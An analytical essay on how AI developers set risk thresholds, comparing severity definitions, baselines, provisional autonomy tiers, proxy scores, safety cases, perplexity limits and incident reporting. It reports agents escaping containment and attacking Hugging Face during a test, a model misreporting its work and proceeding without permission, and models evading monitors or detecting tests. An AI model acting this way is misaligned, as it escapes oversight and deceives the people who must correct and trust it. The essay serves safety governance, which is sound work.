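A count of deaths and dollars can also miss part of the harm. People who survived a permanent loss of control might have no say in how they were governed. A developer that considers such an event worse than another that kills as many people should add this loss to its severity scale and explain how much it counts, rather than use a lower limit for autonomy without saying so.

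The benefits argument is stronger. People accept some risk from electricity and medicine because they want both, and Koessler and colleagues agree that a more beneficial activity can justify a less strict limit. Maritime regulators tried to calculate how much risk the benefits of shipping justify. They took the ratio of benefits to deaths in aviation, which has good statistics, and applied it to shipping, using company revenue to measure benefit. Revenue would be a poor measure of AI's benefits, because a company earns little of the value of a scientific discovery that others make with its model.

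However, most of the benefits of a general-purpose model, such as its usefulness in programming, medicine and education, come from releasing the model as a whole, whichever domain the risk comes from. The burden of safeguards does differ by domain. A biology filter blocks some legitimate research, while a log of an agent's actions blocks almost none. HSE's scheme already allows for this, since two activities with the same upper limit can have different levels of risk below it, depending on how burdensome further protection would be. A developer could likewise reduce autonomy risk well below its limit if good monitoring imposed little burden, and still apply the same limit to every domain.

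Consent justifies different limits in other industries. HSE accepts ten times as much risk for workers as for members of the public, who have the risk imposed on them. *Understanding risk tolerance criteria* (2012), a paper by the consultancy Primatech, also supports cautious limits on public risk because it is involuntary. This argument justifies different limits for different groups of people, but not for different causes of death. Hardly anyone who might die in a pandemic, an attack on a power grid or an AI takeover has agreed to the risk, so lack of consent is a reason to be strict in every domain about disasters that kill thousands of strangers. A business that connects an agent to its own files has accepted some danger to those files, which is a fair reason to be more relaxed about small losses to such customers.

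Public fear is harder to dismiss as a reason for tolerating less harm in some domains than in others. In *Valuation of health and safety benefits*, a report on research for HSE, Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues describe it as well known that people fear death from some causes considerably more than from others. British policy sometimes reflects such concerns. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in 1993, the government began licensing adventure centres, although the historical risk was low and licensing was normally for activities such as running a nuclear plant. A government might reasonably decide that its citizens want extra protection from rogue AI, even if that means less protection from something deadlier. Its tolerance for harm would then really differ between the two. Koessler and colleagues argue that elected governments should decide what risk is acceptable in general.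 Governments should make this decision too, because a company that invokes public fear can too easily pick the fears that suit it.

### What counts as severe harm today

OpenAI already uses one definition of severe harm for all the categories in its Preparedness Framework, but it sets a much lower threshold in its document for regulators. The NotPetya attack caused about $10 billion in damage, ten times the lower threshold.

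These definitions also imply an exchange rate between lives and money, because each gives a number of deaths and a financial loss that count as equally serious. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes a similar definition from xAI that covers only misuse. Britain's National Risk Register, as quoted by the Frontier Model Forum, also defines catastrophic events by a number of deaths or an equivalent financial loss.

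| Definition | Deaths | Economic loss | Loss equivalent to one death |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands, including grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars | About $100 million |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 | $1 billion | $20 million |
| xAI | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | $10 million |
| UK National Risk Register | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions of pounds | About £20 million |

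The last column divides the smallest qualifying loss by the smallest qualifying number of deaths, with "thousands" taken as 2,000, "hundreds of billions" as 200 billion and "tens of billions" as 20 billion. None of these organisations presents its definition as a price for a life, and they probably chose round numbers for convenience. But because most of the damage from cyberattacks is financial, a developer whose ratio is $100 million per death will be slower to call a cyberattack severe than one whose ratio is $10 million. It would be more lenient about cyber than about biology, even though it applies the same definition to both.

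### Different safeguards under the same words

OpenAI also uses the same phrase in every category to describe how much risk may remain, requiring safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" it. The required measures differ, however. At the High level, self-improvement requires only security controls, while every other category requires additional safeguards.

This doesn't prove that OpenAI tolerates more harm from self-improvement. A filter against misuse would do little about a model that speeds up OpenAI's own research, and the High level for self-improvement is only an early warning. At the Critical level, the same rule on halting development applies to all three categories.

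Still, the list of safeguards for self-improvement is short. Security controls make a model harder to steal, but they don't stop OpenAI's own staff from using it to accelerate research, which is the danger the category describes. OpenAI could defend the short list by showing that the remaining risk at the High level is about as low for self-improvement as for biology. It would need to estimate the remaining risk in each category, and it has not published such estimates.

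### How the frameworks scored on risk tolerance

Other developers are no more specific. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. One or two researchers initially scored each framework from 0 to 100 per cent on every criterion, and others checked the scores for consistency. The criteria on risk tolerance asked whether a company had described the most risk it would accept in each domain, combined severity with probability, and explained how it chose the level.

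Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining its risk tolerance. Meta got 22 per cent, OpenAI 16 and xAI 13, and almost all the others were below 10. Meta did fairly well at describing in words the outcomes it wants to prevent, but no company stated the highest probability it would accept for a harm of a given severity.

The assessment also found gaps that affect autonomy in particular. xAI gave figures for misuse but no tolerance for loss of control. Google explicitly set no risk acceptance criteria for the misalignment levels in its framework at the time, because it considered those levels exploratory. Without a tolerance for autonomy, nobody can tell whether either company was stricter about autonomy than about weapons.

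The scores have limits because Stelling and colleagues read only published frameworks, so a company with a careful private standard would score badly. They checked whether commitments were present but did not judge their quality, and they deliberately used a demanding benchmark from industries with decades of practice. They also assessed a version of Anthropic's policy that the company has since replaced. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has not changed, but its document for regulators goes somewhat further. It commits the company to consider the scale and probability of residual harm, and to write down why it accepts a risk and what would make that reasoning fail, but it does not state an acceptable probability.

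### Added to what?

A limit on the risk a model adds needs a baseline to measure from, which can be fixed at one date or updated to reflect whatever is already available. The Frontier Model Forum explains that a fixed baseline may hold back a careful developer whose rivals use weaker safeguards.

A moving baseline can lead to what the Forum calls "risk creep". Suppose the annual chance of a catastrophic attack is 10 in 10,000 and no model may add more than 1 in 10,000. A developer releases ten models in a row, each adding 0.9 in 10,000 compared with the one before. Every model passes, but together they raise the annual risk to 19 in 10,000. With a fixed baseline, the second model would have failed, because the first two together add 1.8 in 10,000.

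Developers also take their rivals' behavior into account when setting the baseline. OpenAI may relax its safeguards in a category if another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the other company. Google reserves some similar flexibility. Koessler and colleagues warn that if developers count the risk they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

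The argument for such clauses is much stronger for misuse than for autonomy. An attacker needs only one model, so if anyone can download one that explains how to make a weapon, a filter on a second model with the same ability prevents little harm. But a rival's badly controlled model doesn't make a developer's own model any safer. Two models that might each escape control pose roughly twice the risk of one, as long as the risks are small and independent. OpenAI's clause covers all its Tracked Categories, including self-improvement, where the main justification hardly applies.

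Autonomy also lacks an equivalent to the no-AI baseline that developers use for weapons. People made weapons and attacked computers before language models existed, so an analyst can at least ask how much more often they will succeed with a model's help. Without AI, the chance that an AI model will escape control is zero. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend limits on the increase in risk where AI makes an existing danger worse, but not for new dangers such as rogue AI, where the whole risk counts. OpenAI's 2024 baseline for self-improvement does not fill this gap because it measures researchers' productivity rather than harm.

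Developers could try using human employees as a baseline, since every company already accepts some chance that one of them will sabotage its work. That would be useful for judging a model that does one person's job, but misleading for a model that runs as thousands of copies, because all of them might share the same flaw.

One tolerance can still cover both kinds of risk if it is an absolute amount. An added risk of 1 in 10,000 a year is the same amount whether the starting risk is 1 in 1,000 or zero. A percentage limit allows different amounts of harm depending on the starting risk. Koessler and colleagues note that a 5 per cent increase in deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than a 5 per cent increase in deaths from sharks. A percentage limit is even less useful for autonomy, because any increase from zero is infinite in percentage terms.

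### The same limit in biology and autonomy

The following example applies that limit to both domains, using invented numbers. Suppose a developer will accept at most an added 1 in 10,000 annual chance of an event with a thousand deaths, and the baseline chance of such an event from a biological attack is 1 in 1,000. The multipliers below are the Hong trial's central estimate of how much AI helps novices at a typical laboratory task and the two ends of its interval. The trial did not measure the chance of an attack, so the multipliers only illustrate how much uncertainty can remain after a good experiment.

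The change in risk is

baseline × (multiplier − 1)

| Multiplier | Annual risk with the model | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | 7.4 in 10,000 | −2.6 in 10,000 | Within the limit |
| 1.4 | 14 in 10,000 | +4 in 10,000 | 4 times the limit |
| 2.62 | 26.2 in 10,000 | +16.2 in 10,000 | About 16 times the limit |

Safeguards would have to remove 75 per cent of the added risk on the central estimate and about 94 per cent on the highest. The developer has a reasonable idea of what it needs to build, although on the lowest estimate it would not need any safeguards.

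The experiment was also too small to test whether a model stays within this limit. With this baseline, the model exceeds the limit if the multiplier is above 1.1, but the Hong trial could not reliably detect even a doubling of the odds of success. A developer would need a far larger trial to detect a 10% increase.

The result depends on the baseline as much as on the multiplier. If the chance of an attack without the model were 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the model would add only 0.4 in 10,000 under the central estimate and would pass. Forecasters' first estimates of the risk of a major outbreak varied widely, so even in biology a developer could pass or fail the same model by choosing a different baseline.

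Suppose that experts' estimates of the risk from autonomy range from 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100 a year. The baseline is zero, so all of the estimated risk counts as added risk. As in the Heron example, the range is wide enough to justify any decision from immediate release to an indefinite halt. The biological range also includes both passing and failing values, but the developer can narrow it by recruiting more volunteers for its experiment, and it has no comparable experiment for autonomy.

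Averaging the estimates doesn't solve the problem. If the developer gives the highest estimate a weight of 1 per cent and the lowest a weight of 99 per cent, the average is just over 1 in 10,000, slightly above the limit. If it gives the highest estimate a weight of 10 per cent, the average is about 10 in 10,000. The result depends almost entirely on how much weight the developer gives the most pessimistic expert, and a company that wants to release its model has an incentive to keep that weight low.

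For now, Koessler and colleagues recommend that developers use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds and inform release decisions, but not as the only test. They also suggest splitting a risk into steps and having different people assess each one, to make the estimates harder to manipulate. For autonomy, one group could estimate how often a model will attempt sabotage, another how often monitoring will miss it, and another how often a missed attempt will lead to a thousand deaths. No group could then easily adjust its answer to bring the overall estimate just under the limit, though all of them would still rely heavily on judgement.

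## How should a threshold be set for a risk with no track record?

Splitting an estimate among several groups doesn't help much when none of them has past cases to work from. Autonomy had almost no past cases until 2026, so people disagreed about whether anyone should set binding limits before better evidence arrived. The International AI Safety Report, a review by about a hundred experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, called this problem an "evidence dilemma" in January 2025. Policymakers who act on thin evidence may adopt useless or unnecessary measures, but if they wait for strong evidence, it may come too late for any measure to work.

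### The case for waiting

An early limit can easily restrict the wrong thing. California's Senate Bill 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which seemed sensible when legislators chose it. But most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with less than that, and many with far less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, an article on a Chinese technology news site. A strict limit at that number could have missed several very capable models while catching weaker ones trained less efficiently.

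Safeguards also take staff time and money. OpenAI reports that tightening security in its research environments brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". If a company has misunderstood the threat, its safeguards may protect nobody while taking engineers away from better-understood dangers. Rules are also hard to remove, because companies hire staff to comply with them and officials rarely want to be the ones who relaxed a safety measure.

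Rishi Bommasani and colleagues give the academic version of this case in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025). They want policy to reflect scientific understanding rather than hype, but they don't recommend doing nothing while evidence is lacking, since they also want policy to help produce it faster.

The American government took a narrower approach when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. It told the centre to focus on "demonstrable risks", and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples, but not autonomy. "Demonstrable" could mean that testers can show the dangerous behaviour happening, in which case escaping a sandbox has qualified since July 2026. It could also mean that the behaviour has already caused serious harm, in which case neither autonomy nor AI-assisted biological attack qualifies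 yet.

### The case for acting first

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. It compares the debate over AI regulation with those over tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s, when companies called for more research to delay regulation.

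The comparison with tobacco is unfair to researchers who sincerely want better data, but it fits AI in one respect, which is that the companies that would have to obey a rule also hold most of the evidence about whether it is necessary. For example, Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment. If outsiders have to prove that a risk is real before a company must disclose anything, they may never get the proof.

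Casper and colleagues therefore want the first rules to produce evidence, and list 15 goals that such rules could serve. Bommasani and colleagues could accept much of this. The two groups disagree less about collecting evidence than about what developers should have to do while others collect it.

### Cost of delay, reversibility and who pays

Part of the disagreement is about how fast models will improve. If they improve slowly, a year of study does little harm and will probably lead to a better rule, but if the dangerous ability arrives within that year, the study will come too late. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI could produce an "avalanche" of advances in training methods as soon as 2027, and that work on alignment and monitoring is unlikely to keep up. Anyone who agrees has a strong reason not to wait for more study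 before setting a threshold.

Too much caution is also easier to correct than too little. A legislature can repeal an unnecessary rule, however reluctantly, but nobody can reverse a permanent loss of control. Missing safeguards also harm outsiders, such as Hugging Face, which had no say in how OpenAI contained its agents.

An example with invented numbers shows how these points interact. Suppose safeguards would cost 1 a year for ten years. The risk has a 20 per cent chance of being real, and if it is, going without safeguards causes an average loss of 20 a year, all of which they would prevent. The table gives the expected total cost of three policies over the ten years.

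| Policy | If evidence settles the question after one year | If evidence never settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent rule now | 10 | 10 |
| No rule until the evidence arrives | 5.8 | 40 |
| Provisional rule, reviewed after one year | 2.8 | 10 |

Waiting beats a permanent rule if the evidence arrives quickly, as supporters of waiting expect. But the provisional rule beats waiting in both columns. It costs 1 in the first year and another 9 afterwards only if the risk is real, for an expected total of 1 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.8. Without a rule, there is a 20 per cent chance of losing 20 in the first year and then paying 9 for safeguards, for an expected total of 0.2 × (20 + 9) = 5.8.

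Waiting is the better choice if the probability that the risk is real is below 5 per cent, the same break-even point as in the earlier rule for precaution. The result also depends on officials being willing to change the rule in response to the review. If they keep it whatever they learn, it costs 10 and supporters of waiting were right to oppose it.

### What the 2026 incidents add

The attack on Hugging Face does not clearly settle the dispute in favour of acting first. OpenAI had no binding threshold for long-range autonomy or replication, but its High level for cybersecurity included a rule on misaligned models that dealt with part of the problem, and the agents still got out.

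The rule worked only if OpenAI judged its models' abilities correctly. Constantin quotes Pachocki's advice after the attack to "expect the unexpected", but OpenAI had decided what to monitor based on what it expected the model could do. A separate autonomy threshold that relied on the same estimate would probably have failed too.

At the High level, OpenAI generally requires safeguards before release, not throughout development. That timing suits misuse, because outside attackers can't get help from a model they can't access. But it suits autonomy badly, because a model can do damage before release, as the agents did during a test.

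The incident still gives some support to the case for waiting. The damage was limited, the companies disclosed it, and within weeks OpenAI had safeguards that fitted the failure better than anything it would have written in 2025. However, nobody chose how large the first incident would be. The main new safeguard, monitoring, is expensive, but its cost could have been justified before the incident.

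The incidents are therefore good evidence for binding duties to contain and monitor capable agents from the start of training. They are weaker evidence for any particular capability threshold on autonomy, because nobody has shown which level of skill separates the models that behave this way from those that don't. Amodei's proposals for federal legislation would similarly require companies to assess risks before each new training run, before using a model internally and before a commercial release, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

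### Provisional tiers

A developer that wants a threshold before it has good evidence can publish one and label it provisional. OpenAI did this for loss of control in May 2026, in its framework for regulators. Its three tiers combine how much a model can do alone with how well it can avoid oversight:

| Tier | Working alone | Avoiding oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Completes complex tasks with several steps, but below the level of an expert | Deceives in narrow scenarios, when someone prompts it heavily |
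| 2 | Has about the same impact as an expert on long, complex tasks | Can reliably evade detection across a variety of tests |
| 3 | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, over long periods | Monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out that it is evading control |

OpenAI calls these tiers "exploratory", except those for self-improvement, and warns that they may change substantially. The label is honest, and outsiders can still compare the next incident with the published text.

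A model reaches the upper tiers by defeating the tests that would place it there, which is a serious flaw in the tiers. A model that could evade detection across many kinds of test might look exactly like a Tier 1 model. Precautionary classification partly deals with this, but OpenAI might never be able to rule out that a sufficiently capable model had reached a higher tier.

The tiers also combine two abilities that may not develop together, so it is unclear where OpenAI would put a model that works like an expert but is poor at hiding what it does. The agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't need to be good at hiding their actions, because OpenAI wasn't monitoring them.

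OpenAI also doesn't attach specific safeguards to each tier. It promises to tailor its protections to the model and to hold back any model whose remaining risk is too high. A provisional tier would be more useful if OpenAI specified at least one modest requirement for models that reach it, such as an outside review before wider internal use.

### Proxy scores

A proxy score is a test result used in place of a harm that nobody can measure. xAI went furthest with this approach. Its Risk Management Framework of August 2025 allowed it to release a model only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, on subjects such as weapons, and gave dishonest answers less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. MASK tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs when a user pressures it.

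These limits are more definite than "sufficiently minimize". If xAI publishes the scores, readers can check whether it kept its promise. But the limits are only loosely connected to harm. If a model answers 1 in 20 restricted questions at random, a user who rewords a question 14 times has about an even chance of getting at least one answer. A model that lied in 49 per cent of the dishonesty tests would pass. No published argument links that limit to a tolerable risk of losing control, and it is hard to imagine one.

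Scores can also improve for the wrong reason. Anthropic automatically rates its models for misaligned behaviour, and a lower score is better. IT之家 reports that the score fell steadily from 3.19 for the small Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for the much larger Fable 5.2. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, cautions that larger models are also more aware that they are taking a test, which makes the trend harder to interpret.

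A developer can avoid choosing an arbitrary number by comparing each model with its predecessor. According to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after it was less honest with users than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission. This is the clearest public case of a developer giving up a release because of how a model tends to behave rather than what it is able to do. A rule that each model must be no worse than the last would be easy to apply, but it would assume that the last model was safe enough. It would also have to account for ability, because a model that misbehaves just as often but can do twice as much is more dangerous.

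### Arguments in place of measurements

When no single test is convincing, a developer can write down why it believes a model is safe and let others attack the reasoning. Anthropic does this in its risk reports. The main advantage is that a lack of evidence counts against releasing the model, because the developer has to argue that it is safe. A written argument can also combine kinds of evidence that share no common scale, such as test results, training records and the strength of a sandbox.

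METR was able to reject a weak part of Anthropic's February argument because Anthropic had written the argument down, and Anthropic's later evidence was better. That depended on Anthropic being willing to publish something embarrassing. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could design a mandatory risk report that an unwilling company couldn't easily game. He points out that even Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy California's law and kept another as its real policy.

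Safety cases are a more demanding form of the same idea. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that a company should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for success. OpenAI's guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents. The requirement would apply during training, which addresses the timing problem that the July attack exposed.

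OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. By November it had introduced them, and a model now needs a safety review before internal use and again before release. Early in training, when OpenAI knows least about a model's tendencies, it relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring. It also has its strongest models try to break out of the research environment, to provide some evidence for the claim that containment works.

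Reasoning that relies on layers of protection can look stronger than it is. OpenAI describes four layers, any of which might stop an incident. Suppose each fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all four fail together once in 10,000. But if there is also a 1 in 100 chance that a common cause defeats every layer at once, the overall chance of failure is about 1 in 100. Underestimating a model could be such a cause, because the same mistake can lead a company to build a weak sandbox, leave the monitoring off and skip the extra tests.

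A good safety case would list the assumptions that several layers of protection share and explain what would happen if each were false. It would also need a reviewer with the power to reject it. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions, with oversight from a board committee, but both groups are part of the company that is waiting to proceed with the training run.

### Limits that depend on monitoring

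OpenAI proposed common limits on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards, beginning with reliable monitoring, before building models beyond an agreed level of ability.

The idea came from Pachocki's essay a week earlier. It combines a measure of progress that determines where developers must stop with a monitoring milestone that lets them continue. Neither requires an estimate of how likely a model is to rebel. A developer can test its monitors by staging examples of known misbehaviour and counting how many they catch, but it can only stage the kinds it has thought of.

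Monitoring is a sensible basis for the threshold. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) describes models that may be getting safer while becoming harder to monitor. In that case, a limit based only on observed behaviour would loosen as the observations became less trustworthy.

The measure of progress is more controversial. Pachocki would base it largely on perplexity, which OpenAI usually reports as a logarithm:

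log-perplexity = −(1 ÷ n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

Each p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so a lower score means better predictions. On OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model that produced important mathematical results about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability rose from about 37 per cent for GPT-3.5 to 47 per cent for the recent model. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

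That uncertainty is his best argument for the measure. A capability threshold requires someone to name the dangerous ability in advance, which is hardest for a risk with no history. A limit on perplexity makes developers stop and examine the model before new abilities appear, whatever they turn out to be.

Kaplan published Anthropic's equivalent figures in response. Perplexity measures a model after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. It misses what reinforcement learning adds later, and IT之家 reports how large the omission can be:

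| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score, on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A log-perplexity limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Capping pretraining alone could also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, still calls log-perplexity an excellent research tool. He would combine several measures, including capability benchmarks on finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and auditors inside the company.

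Pachocki also concedes that nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach, since some text is inherently unpredictable. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 could therefore be a small advance or a very large one. It would remove about 44 per cent of the remaining avoidable error if the lowest possible score were 0.60, but only about 15 per cent if it were 0.30.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) raises two further problems. First, companies could manipulate the score. For example, a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but might still be extremely capable. That trick would be obvious, but auditors would have to look for subtler ones. Second, companies could keep discovering better training methods while the limit held, then apply them all at once when it ended.

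Larsen and colleagues nevertheless support the proposal, though they would prefer to limit research into new training methods as well. They consider perplexity harder to game than a promise to write a good safety case, because it is at least a concrete number. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR researcher who thinks perplexity is a better basis than computing power, since much of the recent acceleration has come from using computing power more efficiently. California's threshold has the same weakness because it is based on computing power.

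There is no limit to enforce yet because OpenAI has not proposed a number. InfoCom notes that OpenAI's text doesn't say who would enforce one and that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's perplexity figures. The proposal would be much stronger with an independent test set, a named judge and a monitoring milestone that a developer could fail.

Anthropic is trying a simpler rule, a time limit. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research into more capable ones. It wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Developers can apply this rule without estimating the danger, and the wait gives testers time to find problems before the model is used to develop its successor. But safety research is exempt, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work.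 Two weeks is also arbitrary, and testers would miss a problem that takes a month to appear.

### Structured expert estimates

Experts can estimate probabilities even when there is no record to calculate them from. Structured methods are meant to make those estimates more reliable than a simple poll. In a common version, each expert privately gives an estimate with reasons, reads the other experts' anonymized reasons, and then revises the estimate. Some methods also test the experts on questions with known answers and give more weight to those who do well.

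Forecasters' estimates can move closer together when they share their answers, as seems to have happened for the risk of a disease outbreak. But forecasters who agree can still be wrong, and there are few past questions about autonomy on which to test their accuracy.

The same expert estimates can put a risk above or below the limit, depending on how they are combined. Suppose one expert puts the annual risk of a catastrophe at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 1 million. The ordinary average is about 1 in 200. The geometric mean, which is the square root of the two figures multiplied together, is 1 in 10,000. If the limit is 1 in 1,000, the developer would have to stop under the ordinary average but could continue under the geometric mean. The developer should therefore choose the method before it sees the estimates.

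Expert estimates are more useful if some of them concern the near future, because these can soon be checked. A developer could ask its experts how often monitors will flag an attempt to exceed permissions in the next three months, and how many of those attempts will succeed. Comparing the forecasts with what happened would show whose estimates deserve more weight, at least on ordinary misbehaviour. It would show much less about who is right on catastrophe, but a safety case that rests on expert judgement should still report how accurate the experts' forecasts were.

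### Building a record from incidents

Of these substitutes, only incident reporting gradually makes the others unnecessary. California's law requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. OpenAI's framework for regulators describes how its staff should investigate an incident, find the cause and decide whether the law requires a report. Amodei also wants companies to be required to publish reports of serious incidents.

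The number of incidents a company reports depends on both how often its models misbehave and how closely it monitors them. Suppose agents at one company cause 50 incidents in a year, and its monitors catch 20 per cent of them, so it reports 10. The next year the agents cause only 25 incidents, but better monitors catch 80 per cent, so the company reports 20, twice as many as before. If regulators or customers punish the company for reporting more, other companies will learn to monitor less.

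Developers can partly correct for missed incidents by searching in two ways and comparing the results. Suppose automated monitors find 40 incidents, a separate human review finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The human reviewers found 12 of the monitors' 40, or 30 per cent. If they found the same share of all incidents, the total is 30 ÷ 0.30 = 100. The two searches found 58 between them, so 42 are still undetected. Biologists estimate fish populations in the same way. The estimate will be too low if the incidents that one search misses are also hard for the other to find, as they would be if a model concealed its actions well.

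Reports are also more useful if every company defines an incident the same way. BusinessToday's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI called for international standards that include shared definitions of high-quality evidence. A shared definition of a near miss would be a good place to start, since near misses are the easiest cases for companies to leave out.

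### When should a provisional threshold change?

A provisional threshold should have an end, or it becomes a permanent rule that nobody had to justify. OpenAI meets part of this requirement by reassessing its framework for regulators at least once a year, publishing material changes within 30 days, and deciding every six months whether its reports on its most capable models need updating. This schedule ensures that someone looks at the tiers, but it doesn't establish what OpenAI would have to find before it stopped calling them exploratory.

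A developer could reasonably treat a provisional threshold as settled once it has evidence of these kinds:

- The test distinguishes between models. Some clearly pass and some clearly fail, and the results don't change much when the tester allows more time or computing power.
- Outside testers get similar results with their own tests.
- Results before release predict behaviour afterwards. Models with worse scores cause more incidents or near misses in actual use.
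- The safeguards that the threshold triggers reduce those incidents.

The third is the most important because it is what a track record would provide. No autonomy test meets it yet. Severe incidents are too rare to check a prediction against, but attempts to exceed permissions may be common enough. A single serious incident can justify tightening a threshold immediately, but it shouldn't settle the threshold, since people tend to write rules that would have stopped the last accident.

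Retiring a threshold requires different evidence, such as a finding that a physical barrier blocks the harm, that another threshold already covers it, or that even the worst credible outcome is too small to count as severe. A model crossing the threshold is not a good reason to retire it, and neither is the cost of the tests.

OpenAI removed persuasion from its risk categories in 2025 without agreed criteria for doing so. It published no study of whether the harm was severe enough, and it had not promised to act on any result that researchers could cite when they disagreed about the decision. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that the removal was a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming, and wondered whether OpenAI was chasing revenue. Another researcher told the magazine that handling the problem through terms of service seemed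 reasonable.

A period without warning signs is often the only evidence available for retiring a threshold, and its value depends on how good the monitoring was. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a risk is real. If it is real, good monitoring has a 50 per cent chance of finding a warning sign within a year. If it isn't, there is a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. One quiet year reduces the probability that the risk is real to about 5.5 per cent, and a second reduces it to about 3 per cent. If poor monitoring had only a 7 per cent chance of finding a warning sign of a real risk, a quiet year would reduce the probability only to 9.8 per cent.

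A developer should also reset part of the count of years without an incident whenever a much more capable model arrives, since it may have abilities that its predecessors lacked. If models keep improving at their 2026 pace, the count for a provisional autonomy threshold could never reach two years. A better test for relaxing the threshold might be whether monitoring has kept up with several successive generations of models.

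Somebody also has to decide when the evidence is good enough. According to Mowshowitz, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It could publish the criteria and keep the incident record in one place. But each company will sometimes have a model close to a threshold while a rival is about to release one, so the body should give the final vote on relaxing a threshold to people whose employers don't sell models.
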